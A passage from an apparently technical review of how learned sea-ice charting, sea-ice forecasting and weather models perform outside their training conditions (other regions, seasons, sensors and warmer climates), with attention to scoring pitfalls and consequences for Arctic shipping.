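A U-Net trained only on the East scored about 90 per cent there but did much worse in the West and the Canadian Arctic. The paper describes this as "significant performance degradation (40-60%)", which could mean a score in that range or a loss of that size. The U-Net trained on the North scored only 20 to 50 per cent in those two regions but 80 to 90 per cent in the East, where it had not trained either. Nearly every model did well in the East, so a developer who tested the North model only there would have concluded that it worked well in new regions.

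Some models did hold up outside their training regions. The U-Net trained on the West scored 60 to 80 per cent in every region tested, and the one trained on the Canadian Arctic scored 80 to 90 per cent both there and in the East. Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the mix of ice types. Models did well where the ice resembled their training data and badly where it included types that were rare in that data.

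The seasonal test divided the year into a melt period and a freeze period. A DenseNet trained on melt scenes from all regions scored 80 per cent on other melt scenes and 45 per cent on freeze scenes, which contain more new and young ice. New and young ice are hard for any model to classify, but the DenseNet trained on both periods scored consistently high in both, so this difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives about 90 per cent for training on melt scenes. The U-Net's scores stayed stable between the two periods. The team also reports that models had trouble with melt ponds when tested on a season they had not trained on, but gives no separate figure.

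Longitude was among the most influential inputs to the DenseNet for most ice types, and position was also important to the U-Net. Both models had therefore partly learned where each type of ice usually lay. This helps when the ice is in its usual places, but in a month like March 2026, when ice reached parts of the Bering Sea where it had rarely been before, it could lead a model to misclassify the ice. It may also explain some of the losses between regions, since the training data from one region doesn't include the longitudes of another. The team measured longitude's influence on the trained models, but reports no transfer test of a model trained without it.

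Separating ice from water is easier than identifying the type of ice. *Enhancing Sea Ice Segmentation in Sentinel-1 Images with Atrous Convolutions* (2023) reports F1 scores above 95 per cent for this simpler task, on test scenes from January and July. These scores weight each class by its number of pixels, so a model can miss a small area of ice and still score well.

*Partial Label Learning with Focal Loss for Sea Ice Classification* (2024) reports a harder seasonal test, in which a model of ice types was trained only on freeze-up scenes and then given a September image from the end of the melt season. Low accuracy was expected, and the paper reports improvements of 19 and 20 per cent over a conventional benchmark model. The model did better than the benchmark on this one image, but the improvements don't show whether either was accurate enough to steer by.

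The *IceBench* scenes come from Canadian and Greenlandic waters and span only four years. They show how much a change of place or season can matter, but not the effect of decades of thinning ice or how well a model would work along the Russian coast.

### Small ice and the ship's radar

Glaciers also shed ice into the sea, and much of it is too small for satellites to detect. *Now We Know?* (2026) includes an iceberg detection test set of 1,355 Sentinel-1 image crops from the Labrador Sea, with 2,191 verified icebergs. According to the paper, the main difficulty is icebergs under 60 metres, because sea ice and the grainy noise of radar images obscure them. In the images that Azad and colleagues used, with pixels 40 to 50 metres apart, such an iceberg would span one or two pixels. A growler, a piece of glacial ice less than about five metres across, would fill only a small part of one pixel.

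The ship therefore has to find growlers itself. Little of a growler floats above the surface, and ice reflects radar less well than steel does, so its echo can be no stronger than those of the waves around it. An operator who turns down the wave echoes may remove the growler as well. The same problem affects a learned radar lookout, and one trained mostly on ships and buoys will also have had few examples of ice. This follows from how radar works, not from measured failure rates.

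### Cameras on the ship

Cameras can show floes that radar misses, but there is little evidence on how well learned models interpret camera images of Arctic ice. Norfleet, Veggeland and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Labeling and Supervised Learning of a Deep Neural Network*, note that fully labelled sets of Arctic ice images are scarce because labelling takes expertise and much manual work. Some of the evidence comes from the Antarctic. *Sea Ice Floe Segmentation in Close-Range Optical Imagery* compares methods for outlining floes in images taken from an icebreaker there in winter, and explains that varied ice blurs the boundaries between floes.

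Pesotskaia and Zerman (2026), in *IceHorizon*, tested a more basic task, finding the horizon. A camera system can use the horizon to correct for the ship's roll and pitch and to estimate the distance to objects on the water. Four widely used sets of maritime images show mainly open water, so the researchers assembled 30 ship clips and 8 drone clips of icy waters from six YouTube videos. They marked the horizon by hand in all 12,360 frames, of which 10,005 came from ships.

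They then compared six methods. Four looked for edges or for differences in brightness and colour, and two added a neural network trained beforehand on other images. On the ship clips, the best method used a network to outline the water and then looked for the longest straight line in that outline. Its average errors were 3 per cent of the image height for the horizon's position and 0.9 degrees for its angle. The lowest average errors without a network were 7 per cent and 3.0 degrees.

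How much a 3 per cent error matters depends on the camera. If the image spans 30 degrees from top to bottom, a 3 per cent error is 0.9 degrees. From a camera 20 metres above the water, a floe 1 km away appears about 1 degree below the horizon. The system would put that floe more than 4 km away if it placed the horizon 0.9 degrees too low, and less than 600 metres away if it placed the horizon 0.9 degrees too high. Most frames had errors smaller than 3 per cent, because a few large failures raised the average.

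On the drone clips, the best method's error rose to 8 per cent. Pesotskaia and Zerman attribute this to fog, mountains and large ice formations, which hid the horizon or created other strong edges. The drone and ship clips show different scenes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fog. The researchers also didn't run the same methods on open water, so the study doesn't measure how much ice reduces accuracy. It does show that networks trained on other images can still help in ice, although finding the horizon is much easier than spotting a low floe beneath it.

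Ordinary cameras capture little in the dark, but heat-sensing cameras still work. In BoatIndustry's *Navigating Through Ice*, a sailing crew reports that one showed icebergs at night off Antarctica because the ice and the sea differed in temperature. This is weak evidence, since the crew's team has a partnership with the camera's maker and gives no detection rates. Thin ice or a wet floe may also be close to the water's temperature, and thick fog weakens infrared light as well as visible light.

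### When the instrument changes

A new sensor can cause a distribution shift even if the ice stays the same. If it reads 3.5 K higher than the old one, the earlier formula adds 5 percentage points to every concentration. A patch with 12 per cent ice then reads 17 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold, so the mapped ice edge moves. The higher readings still fall within the normal range, so an alarm for unfamiliar images might not go off. Scientists correct the offset by comparing the two sensors over a period when both observe the same ice.

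The long microwave record contains several such changes. It began in October 1978 with NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, and from 1987 it relied mainly on US Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) satellites, whose latest microwave sensor is SSMIS. NSIDC's *SSMIS Data Discontinuation Affecting Sea Ice Index and Sea Ice CDR* (2025) reports that NSIDC learned on 24 June 2025 that the Department of Defense would stop processing SSMIS data within a week. NSIDC warned users to expect a gap and suggested a prototype AMSR2 product in the meantime. It had not fully calibrated this prototype against the older data, and the prototype gave different ice extents because AMSR2 detects the ice edge better.

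The cut-off then moved to 31 July. Shortly before that date, after other government bodies had responded to the planned cut-off, the Navy agreed to keep supplying data until the sensor failed or the programme ended in September 2026 (Navy Times, *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026*, 2025). Gaps in the data had already become more frequent since late spring, when the Department of Defense gave the processing a lower priority, according to NSIDC (2025), which advised users to start evaluating AMSR2 products.

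NSIDC discontinued the prototype too, on 1 September 2025, after NASA stopped processing the data behind it. Anyone who had switched to it in July needed another source within about two months. NSIDC then scheduled new AMSR2 versions of its main concentration records for 13 January 2026 and planned to retire the SSMIS versions two days later. Another long-running series, NSIDC's *Sea Ice Concentrations from Nimbus-7 SMMR and DMSP SSM/I-SSMIS Passive Microwave Data*, ends on 31 December 2025. By September 2026, NASA was using AMSR2 to continue the record. AMSR2 has been in orbit since 2012, so it will need a replacement too.

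To limit the jump, NSIDC reduces the AMSR2 data for the long record to the coarser resolution of SSMIS. It also distributes separate products at AMSR2's finer resolution and warns users not to mix the two. A developer who trained a model on the old record should continue with the coarser series. The finer maps show the ice edge better, but the model was not trained on maps like them.

These notices describe gaps and differences in the data, but not how much error they caused in any ship's forecast or route. *KAMERA* (2025) describes a clearer case of harm, in a system that counts seals on Arctic ice from aircraft using a model that detects warm spots in thermal images. The model found at least 93 per cent of the marked spots in validation images, but did worse in a preliminary look at the 2025 survey. The developers don't say how large the drop was, but attribute it to new thermal cameras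 with updated calibration.

Radar charting models may depend on their instrument too, because satellites differ in noise, calibration, viewing angle and resolution. Azad and colleagues hoped that training a model on both Sentinel-1 and RADARSAT images would make it less dependent on either mission. On the images used to choose between versions of each model, the two jointly trained designs scored 81.4 and 81.5 per cent overall, compared with 79.1 for the model trained on Sentinel-1 alone. On separate test images, however, they scored 75.4 and 75.3 per cent, and the Sentinel-1 model scored 77.3. Each model was tested on images from the same satellites it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a Sentinel-1 model would lose on RADARSAT images.

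## Sea ice forecasts in years unlike the training years

A learned ice forecast starts from an ice map and uses patterns from earlier years to predict how the ice will change. Tests on later and unusual years show how well those patterns still hold.

### How MET-AICE turns a map into a forecast

MET-AICE, the Norwegian model from the previous section, forecasts ice concentration in the European Arctic for each of the next ten days, on a grid of 5-kilometre squares. It has run daily since March 2024. Palerme and colleagues believe it is the first machine learning system in regular operation for such short-range sea ice forecasts.

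The model takes five maps as input. One shows the previous day's ice concentration from the AMSR2 satellite sensor, and another marks land and sea. The other three come from the weather forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and show near-surface air temperature and the wind in two directions. Each weather map is an average from the start of the forecast to the day being predicted, so the ice forecast for day 4 uses the mean wind over four days. Because these averages differ between lead times, the team trained ten networks, one for each forecast day.

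Each network is a U-Net with about 39 million parameters. It reduces the maps to coarser grids in five steps, which lets it relate each square to conditions far away, and then restores the 5-kilometre grid in five more. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the mean squared difference between predicted and observed concentrations.

Palerme and colleagues trained each network on about 400 forecasts, one a week from 2013 to 2020. Daily forecasts would have given seven times as many cases, but ten-day forecasts that start a day apart overlap by nine days. Training on weekly forecasts gave better results than training on daily ones at lead times beyond one day. The team thinks this is probably because the networks overfitted less, that is, they learned fewer accidental features of the training cases. The team tuned the model on data from 2021 and tested it on data from 2022.

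The paper also tested a design that runs the one-day network ten times, feeding each prediction into the next run. In 2022–2024, its concentration errors were about 19 per cent larger than those of the ten separate networks.

MET-AICE contains no equations for melting or drift, and its inputs include neither ice thickness nor recent ice motion. It could therefore go wrong as the ice thins, like the wind-only drift model described earlier.

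### Measuring errors at the ice edge

The simplest way to score a forecast is to compare the predicted and observed ice extent for the whole Arctic. Let O be the area where the forecast shows ice but the sea is open, and U the area where the forecast shows open water but there is ice. Then

error in total extent = |O − U|

integrated ice edge error = O + U

If the area where a forecast wrongly predicts ice (O) equals the area where it misses ice (U), the error in total extent is zero, however large both areas are. The integrated ice edge error adds the two areas, so they cannot cancel. Dividing it by the length of the observed ice edge gives the ice edge distance error, which is roughly the average distance between the forecast and observed edges.

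Suppose the ice edge is 4,000 km long. The forecast puts it 60 km too far south along 1,000 km in the Barents Sea and 60 km too far north along 1,000 km in the East Siberian Sea, and is correct elsewhere. The area where the forecast has too much ice (O) and the area where it has too little (U) are each 60,000 square kilometres, so the total extent is correct. The integrated ice edge error is 120,000 square kilometres, and the ice edge distance error is 30 km. A ship in the East Siberian Sea would still meet the ice 60 km earlier than forecast, since the 30 km is an average along the whole edge, including the parts forecast correctly.

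Averaging the concentration error over all squares can also hide an error at the ice edge, because the average includes many squares in the middle of the pack or far out in open water, which are easy to predict. Most of the error comes from the narrow zone in between, where ships are most likely to sail. Palerme and colleagues found MET-AICE's largest errors in this zone, and those errors grew with lead time.

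A model can also improve its average score by blurring the map. Palerme and colleagues showed this by using one day's satellite map as the forecast for the next day. Blurring the map with a 10-kilometre filter lowered the root-mean-square error by 8.4 per cent, although it added no information about the next day. The ice edge distance error fell by only 0.5 per cent with the lightest blur and rose with stronger ones.

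MET-AICE tends to smooth the ice edge because it was trained to minimise squared error. When the edge's future position is uncertain, predicting intermediate values gives a lower error on average than predicting a sharp edge in the wrong place. Its maps become smoother as the lead time increases, partly for this reason and partly because the weather inputs are averages over several days. In the forecast issued on 1 February 2025, patches of ice between Svalbard and Bjørnøya disappeared sooner than they did in reality.

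### MET-AICE's first year in operation

From April 2024 to March 2025, MET-AICE's root-mean-square error was about 31 per cent lower than a persistence forecast's, on average over the ten lead times. Its ice edge distance error was about 32 per cent lower, and it placed the edge more accurately than persistence on 92 per cent of days. These scores use AMSR2 maps as the truth.

On the same measure, MET-AICE did better at every lead time than three physics-based systems: ECMWF's weather forecasting system, the Arctic Ocean model TOPAZ5 and the regional model Barents-2.5. Without correction, none of the three beat persistence in any month at a lead time of one day. Their errors seem to come mainly from an inaccurate starting map. When Palerme and colleagues subtracted each model's initial difference from the satellite map from its later forecasts, the physics-based models improved considerably,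 but MET-AICE still did better.

This comparison favours MET-AICE, because the team scored it against the same kind of map it was trained to predict. Ice charts, which analysts draw mainly from finer images, provide a more independent check. When the team scored the forecasts against these charts, reusing the previous day's chart gave a more accurate ice edge on average than MET-AICE at lead times of one and two days. MET-AICE beat the previous day's chart on only 28 per cent of days at a lead time of one day, but on at least 74 per cent of days at three days or more. From three to ten days, its average ice edge error was about 23 per cent lower than the chart's.

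MET-AICE did worse in summer. From July to September, which is most of the shipping season on the Northern Sea Route, its three-day forecasts had larger errors than chart persistence. Palerme and colleagues attribute this to the satellite maps, which differ most from the charts near the summer ice minimum. In those months, a crew that can get a recent chart may therefore do better to rely on it than on MET-AICE for the next three days. MET-AICE covers the European Arctic, so this might not hold further east.

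The team also made ten versions of each forecast, each using a different ECMWF weather forecast, to estimate the probability of ice in each square. These probabilities were overconfident. When the predicted chance of ice was low, ice occurred more often than predicted, which is more dangerous for a ship than the opposite error. The three physics-based systems were also overconfident, but MET-AICE was particularly so in its one-day forecasts.

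Palerme and colleagues' other test covered 2022 to 2024, all outside the training period. MET-AICE's errors were about 28 per cent lower than those of persistence forecasts and varied little between years. The team concludes that the model doesn't need retraining every year. However, the training and test years all fall within the plateau in September sea ice extent since 2007, so the test shows only that the model is stable across fairly similar years. The team says that learned systems can have low bias if their training period covers the vast majority of situations in which they will be used.

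### IceNet and the record summers

The difference between training and use was greater for IceNet, an older model. Andersson, Hosking and colleagues (2021), in *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning*, trained it to forecast monthly average ice for the next six months on 25-kilometre squares. Palerme and colleagues consider it the first machine-learning system for forecasting ice to go into operation.

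IceNet combines 25 U-Nets, which all take the same 50 input maps. These include ice concentration for the past 12 months, 11 climate variables such as temperature, wind and sunlight, and a linear forecast that extends each grid square's trend from the previous 35 years. For each square, IceNet gives the probabilities of open water, partial ice and nearly full ice.

The satellite record contains only about 40 examples of each calendar month, so the team first trained the networks on 2,220 years of climate simulations, then on observations from 1979 to 2011. The simulations covered 1850 to 2100, including future decades with higher greenhouse gas levels. The team used 2012–2017 as validation years to decide when to stop training, choose the networks' settings and calibrate their probabilities. It did not use data from January 2018 to September 2020 until the model was finished.

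Andersson and colleagues scored the forecasts by the percentage of squares correctly classed as ice or open water. They compared IceNet with the linear trend and with SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal model. Three months ahead, IceNet's September forecast was more accurate than SEAS5's in seven of the nine years from 2012 to 2020, and more accurate than the trend in eight. SEAS5 was usually better one month ahead, probably because IceNet receives only monthly averages, which omit detail about the latest ice and weather.

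Those nine years include 2012 and 2020, which had the two lowest September extents recorded up to then. IceNet was far more accurate than both alternatives in those two years. It also did reasonably well in 2013, when there was an unusually large amount of ice, although the other two forecasts had an advantage that year because they tended to predict too much ice.

The 2012 result is only limited evidence that a model can cope with a summer outside its observed training range, because 2012 and 2013 were validation years, which the team used to shape the model. IceNet's average accuracy was just 0.13 per cent higher in the validation years than in the test years, which suggests that the validation results weren't greatly inflated. But 2020 is the only extreme September that the team hadn't used to shape the model, and one summer is a small sample.

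The simulated future years gave IceNet examples of an Arctic with less ice, but they probably explain little of its success. Training on them raised accuracy by only 0.26 per cent on average, and slightly reduced it for September forecasts more than three months ahead. Andersson and colleagues suggest that the simulations may represent summer melt poorly. IceNet may instead have succeeded because its inputs include the trend forecast and the past year's ice, which give it information about the recent decline even without retraining.

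IceNet also estimates a zone where the ice edge is likely to be. This zone had to cover about 24 per cent of the study area, averaged over all lead times in the validation years, to contain the real edge 90 per cent of the time. A zone that wide may help a shipowner choose the month of a voyage, but it is too wide for choosing a channel between islands. Later learned models such as MET-AICE and IceNest have moved towards daily forecasts on finer grids.

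### Fewer inputs and unusual months

In *Investigating the Impact of Feature Reduction for Deep Learning-based Seasonal Sea Ice*, Uebbing, Joakimsen and colleagues tested how many of its 50 inputs IceNet needs. They trained three versions, each with ten networks, on observations from 1980 to 2011 and used no climate simulations. The first version kept all 50 inputs. The second dropped the climate variables and kept 21 inputs, including 12 months of past ice and the trend forecast. The third had only ten inputs, including a single month of past ice.

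On average across all forecasts for 2012–2020, the version with 21 inputs was the most accurate at every lead time, exceeding the full version's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The version with ten inputs was more accurate than the full version at lead times of up to two months, but less accurate at longer ones.

The researchers looked separately at the 10 per cent of months in which the linear trend forecast was least accurate, which they classed as anomalous. In these months the full version was the most accurate at every lead time. Its advantage over the version with 21 inputs grew to about 1.2 percentage points at six months.

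The experiment doesn't test why the order changed, but the short record may help explain it. In an ordinary month, past ice and its trend already predict most of the outcome. The climate variables add little, and with only 32 years of observations, a network can mistake chance patterns in them for real ones. In an anomalous month, the ice departs from its trend because something else has changed, such as the wind, temperature or amount of sunlight, and a model without those variables has no information about that change. The version that scores best on average may therefore be the wrong choice for an unusual season.

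The gap between versions was usually smaller than the spread among the ten networks of each version, and Uebbing and colleagues caution that the differences may not be significant. The anomalous group also contains only about ten months. In September 2013, one of the best-known anomalies, both smaller versions were instead about a percentage point more accurate than the full one in forecasts made a month ahead.

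In September 2013, all three versions predicted too much ice from the seas north of Europe to central Russia, and too little north of eastern Russia, Alaska and Canada. These errors would have partly cancelled in the total extent, but a ship entering the Northern Sea Route from the Bering Strait could have met ice where the forecast showed open water. The full version, the only one with wind as an input, did no better at predicting this distribution.

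### Days of extreme ice loss

Monthly forecasts average over the storms and warm spells that can remove ice within days. In *Understanding the Forecast Skill of Rapid Arctic Sea Ice Loss*, McGraw, Blanchard-Wrigglesworth and colleagues examined daily forecasts of rapid ice loss from 1999 to 2014. The forecasts came from four physics-based systems, rather than learned models, from the UK Met Office, ECMWF, Météo-France and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They used damped persistence as a baseline, which assumes that today's departure from normal conditions will fade at its usual rate.

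They classed a day as one of extreme ice loss if the change in ice extent over the five days around it was among the most negative 5 per cent. In the Siberian seas, most such days fell in July and August. For each lead time, they then calculated the ratio

R = error on extreme-loss days / error on all other days

where the error is the root-mean-square error in the ice extent of a region. In summer, R was above 1 for most systems in most regions, so the forecasts were worse on extreme days. The difference was smaller in winter, when R stayed below 2.

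McGraw and colleagues followed forecasts that had started about two weeks before an extreme event to see what happened after it began. In the East Siberian, Chukchi and Beaufort seas, the error rose when a summer event began and, in most systems, stayed higher than usual for the rest of the forecast, which could be several weeks. This was clearest in the damped persistence forecast. The Met Office system was an exception for two of the weeks, and the team suspects this was because it had few cases.

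From 28 July 2012, ice in the same seas disappeared at an extreme rate for almost three weeks, a period that included a powerful cyclone. Met Office forecasts that started just before or during the loss predicted its size correctly, but those that started more than a week ahead predicted it too early. ECMWF forecasts that started before or at the start of the loss predicted much too slow a decline and did not catch up later.

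A crew can limit this damage by discarding a forecast made before the event and using one that starts from a new ice map, but the new forecast depends on the map being accurate. In McGraw and colleagues' comparison, the ECMWF system had up to 15 per cent too little ice in some months within the first two days of a forecast. The systems they examined have changed since, so the errors may now differ in size.

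How learned models perform on such days is less clear. Palerme and colleagues report MET-AICE's errors by month and location, but not by the speed of ice loss. Extreme-loss days are by definition only 5 per cent of all days, so by the inequality given earlier, a model with a low average squared error in training could have an average up to 20 times as high on those days, or about 4.5 times in root-mean-square terms. This is a worst case, and MET-AICE receives forecast winds and temperatures that may indicate a sudden change. In early February 2025 it predicted fairly well how an area of open water near Franz Josef Land grew and then closed, but it underestimated the closing, so a ship there would have had less open water than forecast.

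### Three decades of September forecasts

If the changing Arctic had made ice harder to predict, forecast errors should have grown over the years. *Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice* (Bushuk, Ali and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a trend in forecasts from 17 physics-based and 17 statistical systems. The groups running these systems forecast past Septembers as if from the start of June, July, August and September. All the statistical systems learned from past data, but many used simple methods such as linear regression. Seven groups described their systems as machine learning, with methods that included neural networks, but IceNet was not one of these systems.

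The forecast systems' average errors in total sea ice extent showed no significant trend from 1990 onward. The errors were largest in 1996, when the ice was unusually extensive, and in 2007 and 2012, when there was very little. But the systems also beat the simple baselines by the most in those years. In 2012, for example, extending the long-term trend gave a far larger error than the average system did.

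McGraw and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a model can be less accurate than usual in an extreme year and still be much better than the alternatives. Suppose a model's error is usually 20 km and the baseline's is 30 km, but in an extreme year they rise to 100 km and 200 km. The model's advantage over the baseline grows from 10 km to 100 km, but a crew that allows for the usual 20 km will underestimate the error by 80 km. A developer can use the comparison with the baseline to choose between forecasts, but a captain deciding how much sea room to leave needs the absolute error.

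The absence of a trend in the errors is limited evidence about learned models. Bushuk and colleagues removed the linear trend from both the forecasts and the observations before calculating these errors, so a system that steadily missed part of the long-term decline would not stand out. Some statistical systems also retrained every year on all past data, and the study cannot separate the effect of retraining from other differences in design. Of the systems that cover 1996, ten are physics-based and four are statistical. Only one of those four uses machine learning, judging by the methods listed, so the errors from the 1990s provide little evidence about such models.

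The researchers say the lack of a trend suggests, but doesn't prove, that September ice is about as predictable as before. Some scientists had expected thinner, more mobile ice to be less predictable. In one climate model, however, predictability rises and falls as the climate warms, with a peak in the 2010s.

The forecasts in the comparison were also more accurate than those submitted in real time to the Sea Ice Outlook, a yearly collection of September predictions. Likely reasons include the selection of better systems and more effective correction of biases. Some corrections may have used data from later years, which forecasters would not have had in real time.

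Forecasts of total extent were better than forecasts of where the ice would be. Most systems predicted September's total extent more accurately than the long-term trend did, even in forecasts started on 1 June. When Bushuk and colleagues scored the ice's location using the integrated ice edge error, only a minority of systems did better than the trend in forecasts started on 1 June, about half did in those started on 1 July, and most did in those started in August. Part of the gap between the extent and location results may come from steady biases, which the team did not remove from the ice edge scores.

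The forecasts did well in the Siberian and Alaskan seas but were worst in the Atlantic sector, where September ice depends on how much ice drifts out of the central Arctic. Physics-based and statistical systems were about equal for the Arctic as a whole, but the physics-based ones were generally better in the Siberian and Alaskan seas. One statistical system, a neural network from the Korea Polar Research Institute, matched the best physics-based systems there. A shipowner who compares forecasts by their Arctic-wide scores could therefore miss a difference that matters on the Northern Sea Route.

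Machine learning showed no clear advantage over simpler statistical methods. Systems without ocean or weather inputs also tended to do better than those with them, which Bushuk and colleagues think may be due to overfitting on fewer than 43 years of data. This tendency agrees with the average result for IceNet's smaller versions. The comparison did not repeat the analysis of inputs for extreme years alone, so it does not show whether the extra inputs helped in those years.

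### Newer networks weeks and months ahead

*IceBench-S2S* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a common test for newer networks, with daily forecasts for 7 to 180 days ahead. It is separate from IceBench, a test of ice charting. The networks train on daily satellite maps from 1979 to 2015, divided into 25-kilometre squares, and are validated on 2016 to 2019 and tested on 2020 to mid-2024. They receive only past ice concentration, with no weather or ocean data.

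The first network compresses each map of about 136,000 values into 1,024 numbers. One of nine forecasting networks then predicts how those numbers will change over the next 15 days, and a decoder turns the result back into maps. For a 180-day forecast, the forecasting network runs 12 times, with each output becoming the next input.

The nine networks use a time series in different ways. Four, including the Transformer, use attention, which weighs how much each past day matters for each prediction. Two are simple linear models, one of which rescales the data to reduce the effect of distribution shift. Two more split the series into faster and slower changes, and the last separates out repeating cycles. All nine use the same compressed maps and training procedure, so differences in their scores should come mainly from the forecasting method.

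The shared compression limits how much the choice of forecasting network can matter a week ahead. Compressing and restoring a map, without forecasting, gave an average absolute error of about 1.25 percentage points of sea ice concentration. The Transformer's error at seven days was only slightly higher, at 1.6 points, so another network in the same system has little room to do much better. By 180 days the Transformer's error had risen to 2.9 points, which leaves more room for the choice of network to make a difference.

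These averages look small because the maps extend as far south as 31 degrees north and include large areas that never freeze. The Transformer's root-mean-square error at seven days was 7.9 points, about five times its average absolute error. A gap that large means the errors are concentrated in a few squares. For example, a forecast that was perfect in 96 per cent of squares and wrong by about 39 points in the other 4 per cent would produce both figures. Real errors vary more than that, but an error of 39 points is enough for a forecast to show open water where there is ice that a ship with a low ice class could not safely enter.

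Xu and colleagues also chose September 2016 and September 2022 to test their networks in extreme conditions. The year 2016 is among the validation years, as 2012 was for IceNet, so only 2022 tests the finished networks on data not used to develop them. The record-low September of 2012 is in the networks' training data.

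## Weather forecasts in a climate warmer than the training data

Ice forecasts such as MET-AICE use wind and temperature from weather forecasts, which crews also need to judge waves, fog and icing. ECMWF has run a learned weather model, AIFS, as a fully operational service since 25 February 2025 (Moldovan et al., 2025, *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). Developers usually train such models on data from 1979 to the late 2010s in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. The midpoint of that period is in the late 1990s, so ships now sail in a warmer climate than the one these models mostly learned from.

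### How a small pull becomes a drift

A learned weather forecast starts from an analysis, a weather centre's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, made by combining the latest observations with a short physics-based forecast. AIFS uses the current analysis and the one from six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. Each analysis includes temperature, wind and moisture at 13 levels, and a set of surface values. AIFS feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Google DeepMind's GraphCast works the same way. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has one network each for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to take as few steps as possible, so a ten-day forecast takes ten steps.

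An error too small to notice in one step can add up over many. Suppose the air over some part of the sea is 10 K (10 °C) warmer than it usually was there in the training years, and each step moves the forecast 1 per cent of the way back to the old average. After n steps, the remaining warmth is

10 × 0.99ⁿ K

The forecast loses 0.1 K in the first step and 3.3 K in 40 steps.

Such a pull can arise if a model lacks an important input. Suppose, again for illustration, that mild winter air lies over open sea that used to freeze. In the training years, 60 per cent of cases with air this mild were over ice, where the air cooled by 2 K within six hours. The rest were over open water, where the air stayed mild. A model without information about ice learns to predict the average, a cooling of 1.2 K. The next step starts from colder air, which was over ice even more often in the training years, so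 the model predicts further cooling. This is a concept shift caused by a missing input, like the one in the drift model that lacked ice thickness.

AIFS and GraphCast were also trained on up to 12 forecast steps in a row, which limits the build-up of errors by penalizing those that grow over three days. Pangu-Weather had no such training. Multi-step training still uses past weather, so it cannot expose a model to the way its errors grow in a warmer climate.

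### Forecasts started in 1955, 2023 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in three climates without retraining them. They believe this was the first demonstration that AI weather models work well across climates. They ran a ten-day forecast with each model from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 K colder than 2023 and stood in for the pre-industrial climate. For 2049, they used a physics-based climate model's simulation of a world about 1.5 K warmer than in 2023 and 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation. They scored each forecast against the dataset that supplied its starting conditions.

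The models remained skilful in all three years. Their root-mean-square errors for air temperature two metres above the surface were about the same in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat larger in 1955. Rackow and colleagues take this as a sign that the processes that drive weather over a few days don't change fundamentally as the climate warms. However, the global average temperature of the forecasts drifted.

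| Model | Drift over ten days, 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 K | little | −0.4 K |
| GraphCast | +0.3 K | little | little |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 K | −0.3 K | −0.7 K |

In 2049, AIFS forecasts cooled by 0.04 K a day and Pangu-Weather forecasts by 0.07 K a day. Pangu-Weather forecasts also cooled by 0.03 K a day in 1955 and 2023, so the warmer climate added about 0.04 K a day, the same as for AIFS. GraphCast's global average temperature stayed close to the simulation's only because cooling over land offset warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, all three models' forecasts cooled in a pattern that resembled the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049, as expected if they were drifting towards the climate of their training data. The 1955 results fit this explanation less well, because AIFS and GraphCast forecasts warmed but Pangu-Weather forecasts did not.

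The 2049 test measures how closely the models follow a simulation made with a version of IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model. This may have helped AIFS and GraphCast, which their developers had fine-tuned on IFS data. Rackow and colleagues think this may be why AIFS had smaller errors in 2049 than in 2023 over the first two days. The switch between datasets could also have caused some of the apparent drift, so the team ran forecasts from simulated data alone, for years including 2020, 2025 and 2049. They found a strong cold bias only in 2049.

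A later test with the same three years, *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models* (Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack, 2026), found larger problems near the poles. It compared AIFS and GraphCast with GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based model with learned parts. Skill fell most at polar latitudes, and in 2049 GenCast had almost none left by day 10. AIFS and NeuralGCM were the most stable, while GraphCast drifted towards its training climate. In Rackow and colleagues' test, by contrast, GraphCast had the smaller global drift in 2049. The newer results come from a conference abstract that gives no error figures for the Arctic, so they are weak evidence for choosing a model.

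### Missing sea ice

For 2049, all three models in Rackow and colleagues' test forecast strong cooling over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost much of its ice. Open water keeps winter air close to the freezing point of the sea, but air over ice can become much colder because the ice insulates it from the water. None of the models takes in or predicts sea ice, and their forecasts drifted towards temperatures that would have been normal when ice covered the area. Rackow and colleagues also mention cooling over the Arctic where ice was disappearing, but give no separate figure for it.

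AIFS has some indirect information about ice because its inputs include the temperature of the surface itself, which in winter differs sharply between ice and open water. But AIFS also has to predict surface temperature at every step, so that value can drift along with the air temperature.

The problem already appeared in forecasts for 2023, when AIFS was too cold in polar regions with little sea ice. GraphCast was too warm in the Arctic. A crew using a forecast that is too cold over newly open water would expect the sea to freeze earlier than it does, while a crew using one that is too warm might stay too long.

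ECMWF has since expanded AIFS, but it does not list sea ice among the additions to the operational model. The first operational version added soil moisture, soil temperature and runoff, according to ECMWF's *Let it snow! How machine learning will forecast snow in the AIFS* (2025). Version 2, which went live on 12 May 2026, added waves, snow and more levels in the stratosphere. With that upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other experimental models, so results for those models no longer describe forecasts it issues.

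*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version in which one network predicts the atmosphere, the surface ocean, waves and sea ice together. Its ice variables are concentration, volume, albedo (how much sunlight the ice reflects), drift and the snow on top. These come from an ocean reanalysis that begins in 1993, so the network was trained on data from 1993 to 2022. It was also trained on new wave data that represent how ice gradually weakens waves, which matters to a ship near the ice edge. In ECMWF's earlier wave products, waves passed unweakened through ice of up to 30 per cent concentration and disappeared in denser ice.

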